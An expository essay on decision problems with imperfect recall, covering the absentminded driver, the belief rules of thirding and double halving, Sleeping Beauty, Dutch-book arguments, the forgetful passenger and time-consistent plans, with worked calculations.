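# Decision problems with imperfect recall, and plans that ratify themselves

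## Decision trees, forgetting and the absentminded driver

In a decision problem with imperfect recall, an agent makes several choices over time and, at some of them, no longer has information it had earlier. The agent may have forgotten what it saw, what it did, or whether it has already faced the current choice. These problems are one-player games with several moves, so they belong to game theory as much as to decision theory. Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and for decades afterwards most game theorists studied games with perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) revived interest in the imperfect case, and its example of a forgetful driver became the standard test case. The puzzle is which plan such an agent should follow, and whether there is any plan the agent would still endorse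 if it reconsidered halfway through.

### The decision tree

The usual model of a decision problem is a tree. Piccione and Rubinstein build theirs from histories, where a history is a list of the moves made so far, starting from the empty list. A history is terminal if no move follows it, and each terminal history has a payoff, a number for how good that outcome is for the agent. After any other history, the next move is either a chance move with fixed probabilities, such as a coin toss, or a choice by the agent. The histories where the agent chooses are its decision points.

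An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them. Suppose a coin lands under a cup and the agent has to guess how it fell. The tree has two decision points, one for heads and one for tails, and both are in the same information set. All the points in a set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the agent could use the available actions to work out where it is. The agent knows the whole tree and which set it has reached. It can form beliefs about its exact position within the set, but it cannot plan different actions for different points in the set.

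A pure strategy names one action for each information set, such as "guess heads". An agent can randomize in two ways. With a mixed strategy, it draws a pure strategy at random once, before anything happens, and then follows it. With a behavioural strategy, it assigns a probability distribution over actions to each information set and draws a new action at every visit. The two are equivalent for the coin under the cup, because the agent makes only one choice, but the difference will matter a great deal later. "Plan" will mean a behavioural strategy, with pure strategies as the special case where every probability is 0 or 1. A plan is ex ante optimal if no other plan has a higher expected payoff when judged before the problem starts.

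### Perfect recall and how it fails

Kuhn explained perfect recall as a rule that lets each player remember "everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices at those moves". Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall* that his formal definition and several later ones are equivalent. The easiest version to apply uses the agent's experience at a decision point, which is the list of information sets it has passed through, including the present one, and the actions it took along the way. A problem has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same experience. The problem of the coin under the cup meets this condition. The agent doesn't know how the coin fell, but it hasn't forgotten anything because it never knew.

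A decision problem has imperfect recall if it fails the test in any way. Rubinstein's textbook chapter *Modeling Limited Memory* gives an example in which an agent picks L or R as a password and must later repeat it. The payoff is 1 for repeating L, 2 for repeating R, and 0 for a mismatch. The agent later knows that it chose a password but not which one, so its second information set contains two points with different experiences. Here the agent forgets its own action, but in another of the chapter's examples it forgets an observation. It sees a chance move and can either stop at once for a certain payoff of 2 or continue and choose between L and R later, when it no longer knows what it saw.

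The password problem shows the difference between mixed and behavioural strategies. A mixed strategy can toss a coin at the outset between "L both times" and "R both times", so the passwords always match. No behavioural strategy can randomize between the two passwords and still guarantee a match. Suppose the agent picks L with probability q the first time and with probability r the second time. The passwords always match only if q(1 − r) and (1 − q)r are both zero. Then q and r are both 0 or both 1, so the agent always picks the same password. The mixed strategy works because the agent remembers the result of the initial toss, whereas it forgets the result of a draw made when it first picks the password. By Kuhn's theorem, mixed and behavioural strategies can produce exactly the same distributions over outcomes when the agent has perfect recall.

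Absentmindedness occurs when one course of events passes through the same information set more than once, so that the agent cannot tell whether it has been in this situation before. Kuhn ruled it out in his definition of a game, as did Reinhard Selten in 1975. It cannot arise in the framework of Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, who treat an action as the set of final outcomes it leaves open and require that two actions available at the same place share no outcome. On a road with two exits that look alike, the action "exit" has to include leaving at the second exit. But "continue", taken at the first exit, also leaves that outcome open, so the two actions share an outcome and the framework excludes the problem. This follows from how they define an action, and it seems a weak reason to dismiss the problem, since there is nothing incoherent about a forgetful person on a road with two similar exits.

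### The driver

Piccione and Rubinstein put the person in a bar, late at night, planning the trip home. He has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area and pays 0. The second leads home and pays 4. If he drives past both he cannot turn back, and he spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, which pays 1. At an intersection he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, and he knows this about himself. He may not use any outside aid, such as a tally on the dashboard. (With a tally he would drive past the first exit, take the second and collect 4.)

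Both intersections lie in a single information set, so the driver has only two pure strategies. Always exiting yields 0, because he leaves at the first intersection. Never exiting takes him to the motel, which yields 1. No pure strategy gets him home, because he would have to take two different actions in the same information set.

Now let him continue with probability p at each intersection, drawing afresh each time. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, reaches home with probability p(1 − p), and drives past both with probability p². His expected payoff at the bar is therefore

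0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. For any p, the payoff equals 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)², so any p other than 2/3 falls short of the maximum by 3(p − 2/3)².

| Probability of continuing, p | First exit (pays 0) | Home (pays 4) | Motel (pays 1) | Expected payoff | Average number of intersections met |
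|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 3/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Tossing a fair coin gives him his best chance of getting home, one night in four. The optimal plan makes getting home slightly less likely, but it reduces his chance of ending up in the disastrous area from a half to a third.

### Why the draw has to be fresh

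The driver gains nothing by tossing a coin once, at the bar. Suppose the toss commits him to continuing at every intersection with probability m, and otherwise to exiting at the first. He gets 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so his expected payoff is m, which is at most the 1 he would get by always continuing. The same holds in every decision problem, with or without perfect recall, because the payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of pure strategies, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If he instead randomizes separately at each intersection, continuing with probability p, then with probability p(1 − p) he continues at the first and exits at the second. This sequence takes him home, and no pure strategy produces it. He can get home because the second draw is independent of the first, but he cannot do any better because he forgets the first draw.

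John Isbell proved in 1957 that this advantage depends on absentmindedness: without it, no behavioural strategy beats every pure one. The proof is short. Take any plan in a problem without absentmindedness, pick one information set, and hold the plan fixed everywhere else. No course of events passes through the set more than once, so the probability of each final outcome contains at most one of the probabilities that the plan assigns there. The expected payoff then has the form

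g + b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … ,

where the b's are the probabilities of the actions at that set and the g's do not depend on them. This is linear in the b's. Shifting all the probability onto the action with the largest coefficient cannot lower the payoff. Doing this at one information set after another turns the plan into a pure strategy that is at least as good as the plan was.

With absentmindedness the argument fails at the second step, because the probability of a single course of events can include the same choice probability more than once, as in the driver's p². The expected payoff can then be a curve that peaks somewhere between 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein add a converse, that every tree with absentmindedness has some payoffs for which randomizing is strictly better. In any such tree, some final outcome requires one action at one visit to an information set and a different action at another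 visit. If that outcome pays 1 and all the others pay 0, no pure strategy can reach it, while any plan that gives every action some probability sometimes does.

The converse holds only for some payoffs. If the payoff were 4 at the motel and 1 at home, the driver's expected payoff would be p + 3p², which is highest at p = 1, so a random device would not help him.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give a tree equivalent to a highway with three exits, where the third pays 10, driving past all of them pays 1, and the first two pay nothing. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is p³ + 10p²(1 − p). The best pure strategy again yields 1, while continuing with probability 20/27 yields about 1.83. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall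 Games* that the ex ante payoff is in general a polynomial in the plan's probabilities, whose degree is at most the largest number of decisions the agent might have to make before the end.

### A person or an organization

Most readers take the tree to describe one person with a limited memory, though this reading does not require memory loss in the ordinary sense. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver who has a perfect picture of every intersection in his mind and still cannot work out that the one ahead is the 17th. The tree represents this failure of inference with the same information set it would use for a failure of memory.

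Isbell instead treats the decision maker as an organization whose agents share the same interests, act at different moments, and follow instructions laid down in advance. The organization "forgets" because its agents cannot communicate, or because it has to keep the instructions simple. In the driver's problem, the organization could be a firm that sends a parcel down the highway and posts a clerk at each of the two intersections. Both clerks have the same instructions, and neither knows which intersection is his. The driver's fresh random draw at each intersection, which can look odd when one person does it, then corresponds to each clerk rolling his own die.

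The organization reading applies more literally to software. Tewolde and colleagues describe a content recommendation system that runs on many phones, which have to act for a day without contacting one another or the operator. A pure strategy would show every user the same content, so the operator would learn very little from the day. If each phone randomizes independently, the content varies without coordination.

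The two readings share a tree and an ex ante optimum, but they suggest different things about what an agent can do once the problem is under way. A person who changes his mind at one intersection can presumably also change what he will do at the next. A clerk with no telephone seems able to change only his own action, though even this is not clear-cut. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 reply to their critics, describes an officer in the field who can see the enemy and an artillery officer who cannot. The first may be unable to describe the enemy's position but still able to tell the second whether to open fire. An information set specifies what the second officer can distinguish, but not whether an order can reach him.

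At the bar, the driver can plan without judging which intersection he is at. He chooses the probability of continuing, p, that maximizes 4p − 3p², which is 2/3. At an intersection, he needs some idea of where he is to decide what to do, and that depends on p. He meets only the first intersection if he always exits, and both if he never does. On average he meets 1 + p intersections per trip, and the larger p is, the more likely he should think it is that he is at the second. Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty assumes that the possible states of the world are independent of the agent's act. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that "being at the second intersection" is not a state of that kind, since the driver is there only because he continued at the first. He therefore cannot review his plan on the road without using beliefs that depend on the plan.

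## Beliefs about one's position when the plan sets the number of visits

An agent can normally use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is to be at each point in an information set. In the problem of the coin under the cup, the heads point and the tails point lie on different histories, so the agent passes through only one of them in any run. It divides the probability of reaching each point by the probability of reaching the set, and the results add up to 1.

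This doesn't work for the driver, because any trip that reaches the second intersection has already passed the first. He reaches the first with probability 1 and the second with probability p, which add up to 1 + p. Conditioning on having reached an intersection doesn't help either. He was certain at the bar that he would reach one, so the probabilities of the three destinations don't change. Even if he knew that he would end up at the motel, he would not know which intersection he was at, since the road to the motel passes both. Conditioning on an event of this kind can only change the probabilities of whole histories, but he wants to know his position within one.

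The decision maker needs a further principle to determine his beliefs, and Piccione and Rubinstein offer two. They find both reasonable and have no firm view about which is right. The principles give the same beliefs in any problem without absentmindedness, so they can differ only when a history passes through one information set more than once.

### Counting visits or weighing histories

The first rule is generalized thirding. Let P(h) be the probability that the agent passes through decision point h if it follows its plan. On reaching an information set X, it believes that it is at h with probability

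P(h) ÷ (the sum of P(h′) over all points h′ in X).

This looks like Bayes' formula, but the denominator is the expected number of visits to X, which can be greater than 1. Piccione and Rubinstein say the similarity is only notational. They justify the rule by long-run frequency. Suppose the driver makes the trip 900 times and continues with probability 2/3. He reaches the first intersection 900 times and the second about 600 times, so 900 of his 1,500 visits, or 3/5, are to the first. If he continues with probability p, the rule assigns probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first intersection and p/(1 + p) to being at the second.

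The second rule, generalized double halving, starts from terminal histories. The plan and the chance moves give each terminal history z a probability P(z). If z passes through X on K(z) occasions, the agent divides P(z) equally among them. Its belief that it is at h is then

(the sum of P(z)/K(z) over all z that pass through h) ÷ (the sum of P(z) over all z that pass through X).

On this view, the random draws determine which history occurs, and being somewhere along that history is no evidence about how they came out. The driver leaves at the first intersection with probability 1 − p, after one visit. With probability p he continues to home or the motel, after visiting both intersections, and that probability is split equally between them. So he is at the first with probability (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2, and at the second with probability p/2.

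| p | At the first intersection, thirding | At the first intersection, double halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

One can think of the rules as two ways of sampling from the 900 trips. A thirder draws one visit at random from all 1,500. A double halver draws a trip at random and then one of the intersections on it. About 300 trips reach only the first intersection and 600 reach both, so the double halver draws the first intersection (300 + 300)/900 = 2/3 of the time. The rules differ because a thirder is twice as likely to draw from a given trip with two visits as from a given trip with one.

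For the driver, the gap is p(1 − p)/(2(1 + p)). It is largest, at about 0.086, when p is near 0.41, and it is zero when p is 0 or 1, because all trips then have the same number of visits. The gap can be much larger when a chance event determines whether the history is short or long.

Tewolde and colleagues simplify the comparison by writing both rules as beliefs about terminal histories. Under double halving, the agent assigns a history z the probability P(z) divided by the probability of reaching X at least once. Under thirding, it assigns K(z)P(z) divided by the expected number of visits. A thirder therefore gives more weight to histories in which it faces the present choice more often.

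### Sleeping Beauty

In the fifth example of Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper, a fair chance move selects L or R. After L the agent makes one choice. After R it faces the same information set, and if it chooses B there, it reaches that set again. Under the plan that always chooses B, the agent therefore visits the set once after L and twice after R. A thirder gives each of these three decision points probability 1/3, while a double halver gives 1/2 to the point after L and 1/4 to each point after R.

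Philosophers know this structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to them in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads? The two belief rules are named after the answers 1/3 and 1/2. Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, traces the problem to Piccione and Rubinstein, while Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, credits what may be the first version to Arnold Zuboff in 1990.

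Elga gave a short argument for each answer before siding with 1/3. The coin is fair and Beauty always knew that she would wake, so waking seems to give her no reason to move from 1/2. But if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. His main argument has two steps. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, the day of the first waking, she should think heads and tails equally likely, so "Monday and heads" and "Monday and tails" must have the same probability before she learns it. Given tails, she also has no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday. The three possibilities therefore each have probability 1/3.

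Halpern questions the first step. Suppose Beauty starts with probability 1/2 for heads and splits the probability of tails evenly between the two days. By Bayes' rule, learning that it is Monday should then raise her probability of heads to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, because she is certain that it is Monday given heads but assigns Monday only probability 1/2 given tails. Halpern argues only that 1/2 is not obviously correct, and doesn't claim that 2/3 is.

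Double halving gets its name because Beauty gives heads probability 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. The news puts her in a new information set, which every history visits exactly once, so the rule gives heads 1/2 again. Conditioning her earlier beliefs would have taken her to 2/3. A thirder goes from 1/3 to 1/2, as conditioning requires. The departure from conditioning seems a real drawback of double halving, since learning the day is ordinary news.

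Thirding also has an awkward case, which Halpern describes. A coin lands heads with probability 0.99, with one waking after heads and 9,900 after tails. The expected numbers of wakings are 0.99 and 99, so a thirder who went to sleep almost certain of heads wakes up about 99% sure of tails. A double halver still gives heads a probability of 0.99. People who think of probability as long-run frequency will accept the thirder's answer, since nearly all wakings follow tails, but it will seem absurd to anyone who wants beliefs about the coin to respond only to evidence about the coin.

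Piccione and Rubinstein show that Beauty can arrive at thirding by an ordinary use of Bayes' rule if the possibilities include the time. In their example, each action takes one unit of time, and four instances have probability 1/4 each: L at time 1, L at time 2, R at time 1 and R at time 2. An agent who learns that it is now facing the choice can rule out L at time 2, when nothing is left to decide. If it always chooses B, three equally likely instances remain, so the probability of L is 1/3. If it chooses B with probability p, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and p/4, and the probability of L is 1/(2 + p). These results depend on weighting the four instances equally, which the decision tree allows but does not require.

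Recent defences of 1/3 use a similar argument. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) describes an outsider, Prince Probability, who revises his forecast when he meets Beauty awake. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) puts his new probability for heads at 1/3 and argues that Beauty also learns something, because she isn't guaranteed to be awake throughout the two days. A halfer can reply that the prince might have found her asleep, but she could never have found herself asleep. The argument for 1/3 works if Beauty may reason as though someone had picked the present moment at random, and much of the disagreement is about whether she may.

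Halpern thinks the difficulty arises because the agent doesn't know the time, not because it forgets. He describes an agent who sees no clock and hears that the experiment is over after one round if the coin landed heads and after two if it landed tails. This agent has forgotten nothing, yet it is as unsure of its position as Beauty is. Halpern's formal framework alone doesn't determine the answer, since one way of extending it to such cases gives 1/2 and another gives 1/3.

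### Bets against the halfer

One might hope to settle the dispute by turning the puzzle into a decision problem, working out which actions each candidate belief would lead the agent to take, and asking whether those actions are reasonable. Conitzer describes this approach in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*

Piccione and Rubinstein use a bet of this kind against double halving, and call it a sort of money pump. Take their example again with the plan that always chooses B. At every visit, someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1.10 if it is on the L branch and loses $1 if it is on the R branch. A double halver gives each branch probability 1/2, so the bet looks worth

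0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = +$0.05,

and it accepts. But on the R branch it accepts twice and loses $2, so the policy of accepting is worth

0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 2 = −$0.45.

A thirder declines, because the expected value of accepting is (1/3) × $1.10 − (2/3) × $1 = −$0.30 per visit. If the agent gets the same offer at every visit and follows the same policy, the thirding estimate per visit times the expected number of visits always equals the value of the policy in advance. The policy of accepting is therefore worth −$0.30 × 1.5 = −$0.45 in advance.

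The money pump, however, works only against a double halver who also values each visit's bet in isolation. The figure of +$0.05 comes from an agent who believes it will always accept but counts only one of its two losses on the R branch. A double halver who accounts for taking the same bet at the other visit counts a loss of $2 on that branch. Its expected value is then −$0.45, so it declines, with its belief still at 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues distinguish a choice that changes only the present action from one that applies at every visit to the information set, and double halving belongs with the second.

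Christopher Hitchcock's bets, which Abramowitz reports, make the loss certain rather than just an average over many trials. Before going to sleep, Beauty can take a bet that wins slightly more than $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking, she can take one that wins slightly more than $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A halfer who evaluates each bet separately accepts them all. After heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and after tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses about $5 either way. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The earlier reply also works here. If she counts both losses after tails, the waking bet is worth about 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −$5, and she turns it down.

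Abramowitz thinks that Beauty should maximize the long-run growth rate of her wealth rather than her expected winnings, because someone who repeatedly stakes everything on favourable bets eventually goes broke. In his version, she stakes a fraction b of her wealth on tails at each waking, at even odds. Before the experiment, she calculates the growth rate as ½ log(1 − b) + log(1 + b). At a single waking, a thirder calculates it as ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b), which is two-thirds of the same function, so both are highest at b = 1/3. He proves that a thirder who accepts only bets with positive growth is safe from Dutch books, and he constructs one against the halfer, who ends up with about 8/9 of her wealth after tails and slightly less than she started with after heads.

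But his halfer also evaluates the bet at each waking on its own. The bet multiplies her wealth by 3/2 after heads and by about 2/3 after tails, so it looks just worth taking if it happens once. If she counts both wakings after tails, the growth factor is (3/2)^½ × (2/3), or about 0.82, and she refuses. The argument against her belief still fails when the goal is growth instead of expected winnings, because her belief alone doesn't determine what she does.

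### What the plan is worth at an intersection

The driver's beliefs also affect how well he thinks he is doing. With p = 2/3 his plan is worth 4/3 at the bar. At an intersection, a thirder thinks he is at the first with probability 3/5, where the plan is worth 4/3, and at the second with probability 2/5, where it is worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2. On average that is

(3/5) × (4/3) + (2/5) × 2 = 8/5.

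Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, find this puzzling. At the bar, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. He would refuse that price as soon as he reached an intersection, even though he knew all along that he would reach one.

They argue that under absentmindedness, the expected value of a plan in the middle of play is not well defined without further assumptions. To show what the assumptions do, they use pairs of a terminal history and a point on it. The driver has five such pairs, and there are two natural ways to spread probability over them. The first measure divides each history's probability among its visits, as double halving does. The second gives every visit the full probability of its history and then rescales the total to 1, which produces a thirder's beliefs.

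| Where the trip ends | Where the driver is now | Payoff | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | First intersection | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Home | First intersection | 4 | 1/9 | 2/15 |
| Home | Second intersection | 4 | 1/9 | 2/15 |
| Motel | First intersection | 1 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel | Second intersection | 1 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Average payoff | | | 4/3 | 8/5 |

Under the first measure the plan is also worth 4/3 on the road, and the puzzle disappears. Under the second it is worth 8/5 on the road. Out of nine typical trips, three end at the first exit, two at home and four at the motel. Their payoffs add up to 12, or 4/3 per trip. If each trip's final payoff is recorded at every intersection it reaches, the three bad trips get one entry each and the six better ones get two. The entries then add up to 24 over 15 visits, or 8/5 per visit. The average per trip is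 still 4/3, but the average per visit is higher because the better trips are counted twice. Grove and Halpern say that the assumptions needed to justify Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation also remove the appearance of paradox.

The first measure keeps the value at 4/3, but it makes the driver's belief about his next action conflict with his plan. In the table's rows where he is at the first intersection, the probabilities are 1/3, 1/9 and 2/9, so, given that he is there, he believes he will exit with probability 1/2. Yet his plan is to exit with probability 1/3, using a random device that he trusts. The second measure gives the correct 1/3. A double halver therefore gets 4/3 only by averaging over whole histories. If he instead combined his beliefs about position with what the plan will do next, he would get (2/3) × (4/3) + (1/3) × 2 = 14/9, which matches neither measure's value.

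### The forgetful passenger

The shift in probabilities doesn't depend on the agent having any choice about the route. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, put a passenger in a car that exits at each of two intersections, X and Y, with probability 1/2. He has no control over the car, cannot tell the intersections apart and doesn't remember whether he has passed one. Let C be the place the car reaches if it drives past both. At the start his probability of reaching C is 1/4. At an intersection he thinks he is at X with probability 2/3 and at Y with probability 1/3, so his probability for C is

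(2/3) × (1/4) + (1/3) × (1/2) = 1/3.

He was certain to reach X and nothing has happened to inform him of anything, yet the probability has gone up.

Suppose that at the start and at each intersection he can pay $30 for a ticket that yields $100 if the car reaches C. On average, the ticket loses $5 at the start and gains $3⅓ at an intersection, so he should refuse it at the start and buy it at X, even though he is certain to reach X. This raises the question of why he should not buy it at the start if he already knows that he will buy it at X.

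The answer is that he cannot decide to buy only at X. A ticket is a bad deal there, just as it is at the start, with an expected loss of $5. At Y it is a good deal, with an expected gain of $20, and the car gets to Y half the time. To have the good ticket he must also buy the bad one. With probability 1/2 he ends up with one losing ticket, with probability 1/4 with two losing tickets, and with probability 1/4 with two winning ones, so the policy of buying at every intersection is worth

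½ × (−30) + ¼ × (−60) + ¼ × (200 − 60) = +$5.

Aumann and colleagues also calculate that a ticket bought at every intersection would be fair at $33⅓, and they infer that 2/3 and 1/3 must be the right probabilities for X and Y. This inference has the same gap as the one from the bets against Beauty. A double halver gives C a probability of 1/4 and would refuse a single $30 ticket, but if he counts all the tickets he would buy on each route, he also expects to gain $5 and buys.

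Their second example has forgetting without absentmindedness. The passenger's probability for C starts at 1/3 and is certain to become 1/2 later. Three equally likely routes are enough to produce this effect if the route to A passes through one information set, the route to B through another, and the route to C through both, with the passenger forgetting the first by the time he reaches the second. In the first set he could be heading to A or C, and in the second to B or C, so C has probability 1/2 in either. With perfect recall, he would know at the second set whether he was on the route to C, so his probability for C would not be certain to rise.

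No history in this example passes through an information set twice, so thirders and double halvers agree on 1/2. Halfers started from the premise that Beauty should not change her belief on waking, since she knew in advance that she would wake. But here the double halver's rule requires him to raise his probability for C from 1/3 to 1/2, even though he knows in advance that he will do so.

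## Why the driver's best plan looks wrong at the intersection

The forgetful passenger could only bet on where the car would go, but the driver can act on his beliefs at an intersection. If he works out his best action there, it differs from the one he planned at the bar.

Suppose he has no random device. His best plan is then to continue, and under that plan thirders and double halvers both give each intersection a probability of 1/2. Exiting pays 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so it is worth

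½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2,

while continuing takes him to the motel from either place and is worth 1. He now wants to exit.

If the driver always exits, he leaves at the first intersection and gets 0. The new reasoning for exiting also fails, because a driver who always exits never reaches the second intersection. He must then be at the first, where continuing is better. Piccione and Rubinstein call this reasoning circular.

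Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles. The first is that an agent who has chosen an optimal plan doesn't need to recheck it when carrying it out, unless its information or preferences have changed. The driver knew he would reach an intersection and still wants the same things, so he should continue. The second is that an agent should always maximize its expected payoff given its present beliefs, and by that standard he should exit.

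Economists usually explain why people abandon their own plans by pointing to a change in tastes or to news about a chance event. For example, someone who decides in the morning not to drink that evening may drink anyway because he wants something different by then. Robert Strotz analysed this kind of conflict in 1956. The driver's tastes stay the same, and all that happens between planning and acting is that he arrives at the intersection.

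*Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) argues that the driver revises his evaluation because he learns that his circumstances have changed, even though he expected the change all along. The paper concludes that the danger of his abandoning the plan is only apparent. This is close to the view of Aumann, Hart and Perry, who hold that he can choose only his present action. It seems right that he learns something, since he was in a bar before and is on the road now. But he could predict this with certainty, so he could allow for it when he made the plan.

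### A random device doesn't remove the conflict

Now let the driver randomize. Let a be his probability of being at the first intersection, and suppose he considers continuing with probability p from now on. If he is at the first intersection, this is worth 4p − 3p², as it was at the bar. If he is at the second, he gets 1 with probability p and 4 otherwise, which is worth 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

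a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

The slope in p is a(4 − 6p) − 3(1 − a), or 7a − 3 − 6ap. It is zero at

p = (7a − 3)/(6a),

which is his preferred probability of continuing if a is at least 3/7. For smaller a he prefers to exit for certain.

If a = 1, the formula gives the optimal 2/3. But a thirder who follows the optimal plan has a = 3/5, and the formula then gives p = 1/3. Keeping the plan looks worth 8/5 to him, and switching looks worth

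(3/5) × 1 + (2/5) × 3 = 9/5.

At the intersection, the driver wants to halve his probability of continuing. If he did this on every trip, his expected payoff, as calculated at the bar, would be 1 instead of 4/3.

In the 900 trips under the optimal plan, the driver visits the first intersection 900 times and the second about 600 times. Switching to 1/3 lowers his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1 at the first intersection and raises it from 2 to 3 at the second. Over all the visits, this is a loss of 300 and a gain of 600, so switching appears to be better. But he reaches the second intersection about 600 times only because he continues with probability 2/3 at the first. If he switches at the first intersection on every trip, he reaches the second only about 300 times, and his total payoff falls from 1,200 to 900. To get the gain without the loss, he would have to switch only at the second intersection,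 and he can't tell which intersection he is at.

A double halver has the same difficulty if he puts his beliefs into this formula. His a is 2/3 under the optimal plan, so he wants to continue with probability 5/12. Piccione and Rubinstein's paradox therefore doesn't depend on which of the two belief rules is right.

It doesn't depend on randomization either. In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein say that the paradox appears in full strength in the pure version, since a driver may have no random device to use. They also have an example in which the agent may randomize but does best not to. It can pass through one information set twice and then reach another. It gets 1 for choosing L all three times, 3 for choosing L, then R, then R again at the other set, and 0 otherwise. If it chooses L with probability q at the set it can revisit and r at the other, the expected payoff is

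q²r + 3q(1 − q)(1 − r),

which is below 1 unless q and r are both 1. The optimal plan is thus always to choose L. An agent following it visits the first set twice, so on each visit it gives probability 1/2 to having already chosen L once. If it has, choosing R at both sets from now on pays 3, and if it hasn't, this pays 0. The switch looks worth 1.5, which is more than the 1 it gets from the optimal plan.

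### Time consistency

Piccione and Rubinstein turn the review at the intersection into a test that one can apply to any plan. Take a plan b and an information set X that the agent reaches with positive probability when it follows b. Let μ(h) be the thirder's probability of being at decision point h in X, computed from b. The value at X of switching to a plan b′ is

V(b′) = the sum over h in X of μ(h) × (the sum over terminal histories z of P(z | h, b′) × u(z)),

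where P(z | h, b′) is the probability of ending at z if the agent is now at h and follows b′ from here on, and u(z) is the payoff. The plan b is time consistent if, at every such X, V(b) is at least as large as V(b′) for every b′.

The beliefs μ come from b even when the agent is evaluating b′, which makes sense if b is the plan that brought it here. The test also lets the agent revise everything it will do from now on, including what it will do if it returns to X. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a very strong criterion because it presumes that the agent can commit to a future course of action. If the agent knows that it may revise its plan again later, it is naive to expect such a commitment to hold.

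If the driver plans to continue with probability p, then a = 1/(1 + p). Substituting this into (7a − 3)/(6a) shows that he would prefer to continue with probability 2/3 − p/2. The plan is time consistent only if the two probabilities are equal, which happens only at p = 4/9.

| Planned p | Belief a | Preferred p at an intersection | Value of the plan at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
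| 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 | 32/27 ≈ 1.19 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |

So the driver has only one optimal plan and only one time-consistent plan, and they differ. Following the time-consistent plan lowers his expected payoff by 4/27 per trip, about a ninth of the optimum. If the test uses a double halver's beliefs instead of a thirder's, the time-consistent plan is p = 1/2, which has an expected payoff of 5/4. This is more than he gets with p = 4/9 but still less than the optimum.

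The optimal plan passes only if a = 1, meaning the driver is certain he hasn't yet passed an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein find this belief unreasonable for someone who continues two times out of three. Halpern nevertheless proposed a test in 1997 in which the agent assumes it is reviewing its plan at the first opportunity. One possible justification is that if the driver now wants to change the plan, he would have wanted to change it at the first intersection too, so this must be the first. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that this gives him no reason to exclude the second intersection when the review confirms his plan. That seems a serious problem for the proposal, because with a = 1 the review does confirm the optimal plan, so the driver can't infer where he is from a wish to change it.

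In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein say that committing to the ex ante optimal plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they admit that they have no firm view about how to resolve the paradox. They don't treat time consistency as advice about which plan to adopt. The disagreement is about what the driver should do if he finds himself free to reconsider.

### Forgetting what chance did

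An agent can have this problem without being absentminded. In the second example in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper, which the opening section described, the agent sees a chance move and forgets it before choosing between L and R. Halpern and Pass (2016) call this the "match nature" game in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*. Chance goes left or right with equal probability, and the payoffs are as follows.

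| Chance move | Stop | Continue, then L | Continue, then R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The optimal plan is to stop after left, continue after right, and choose R at the end. It is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. The main alternative is to continue after left, stop after right, and choose L at the end, which is worth 2.5.

But when the agent sees that chance went left, it can get 3 by continuing and choosing L, while its plan gives it only 2. The optimal plan is therefore not time consistent, and Halpern and Pass point out that no other plan is either. After left the agent wants to end with L, and after right it wants to end with R, but L and R belong to a single information set, where it can plan only one action. The driver, by contrast, has one plan that it would keep on review.

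If the agent could revise its plan after seeing the chance move, it would get 3 or 4, which averages 3.5. Piccione and Rubinstein take this to show that the timing of the decision matters. An agent that can see the chance move before choosing between L and R does better than one that has to decide everything in advance. An agent with perfect recall would gain nothing by waiting, because it could make its plan conditional on what it would see.

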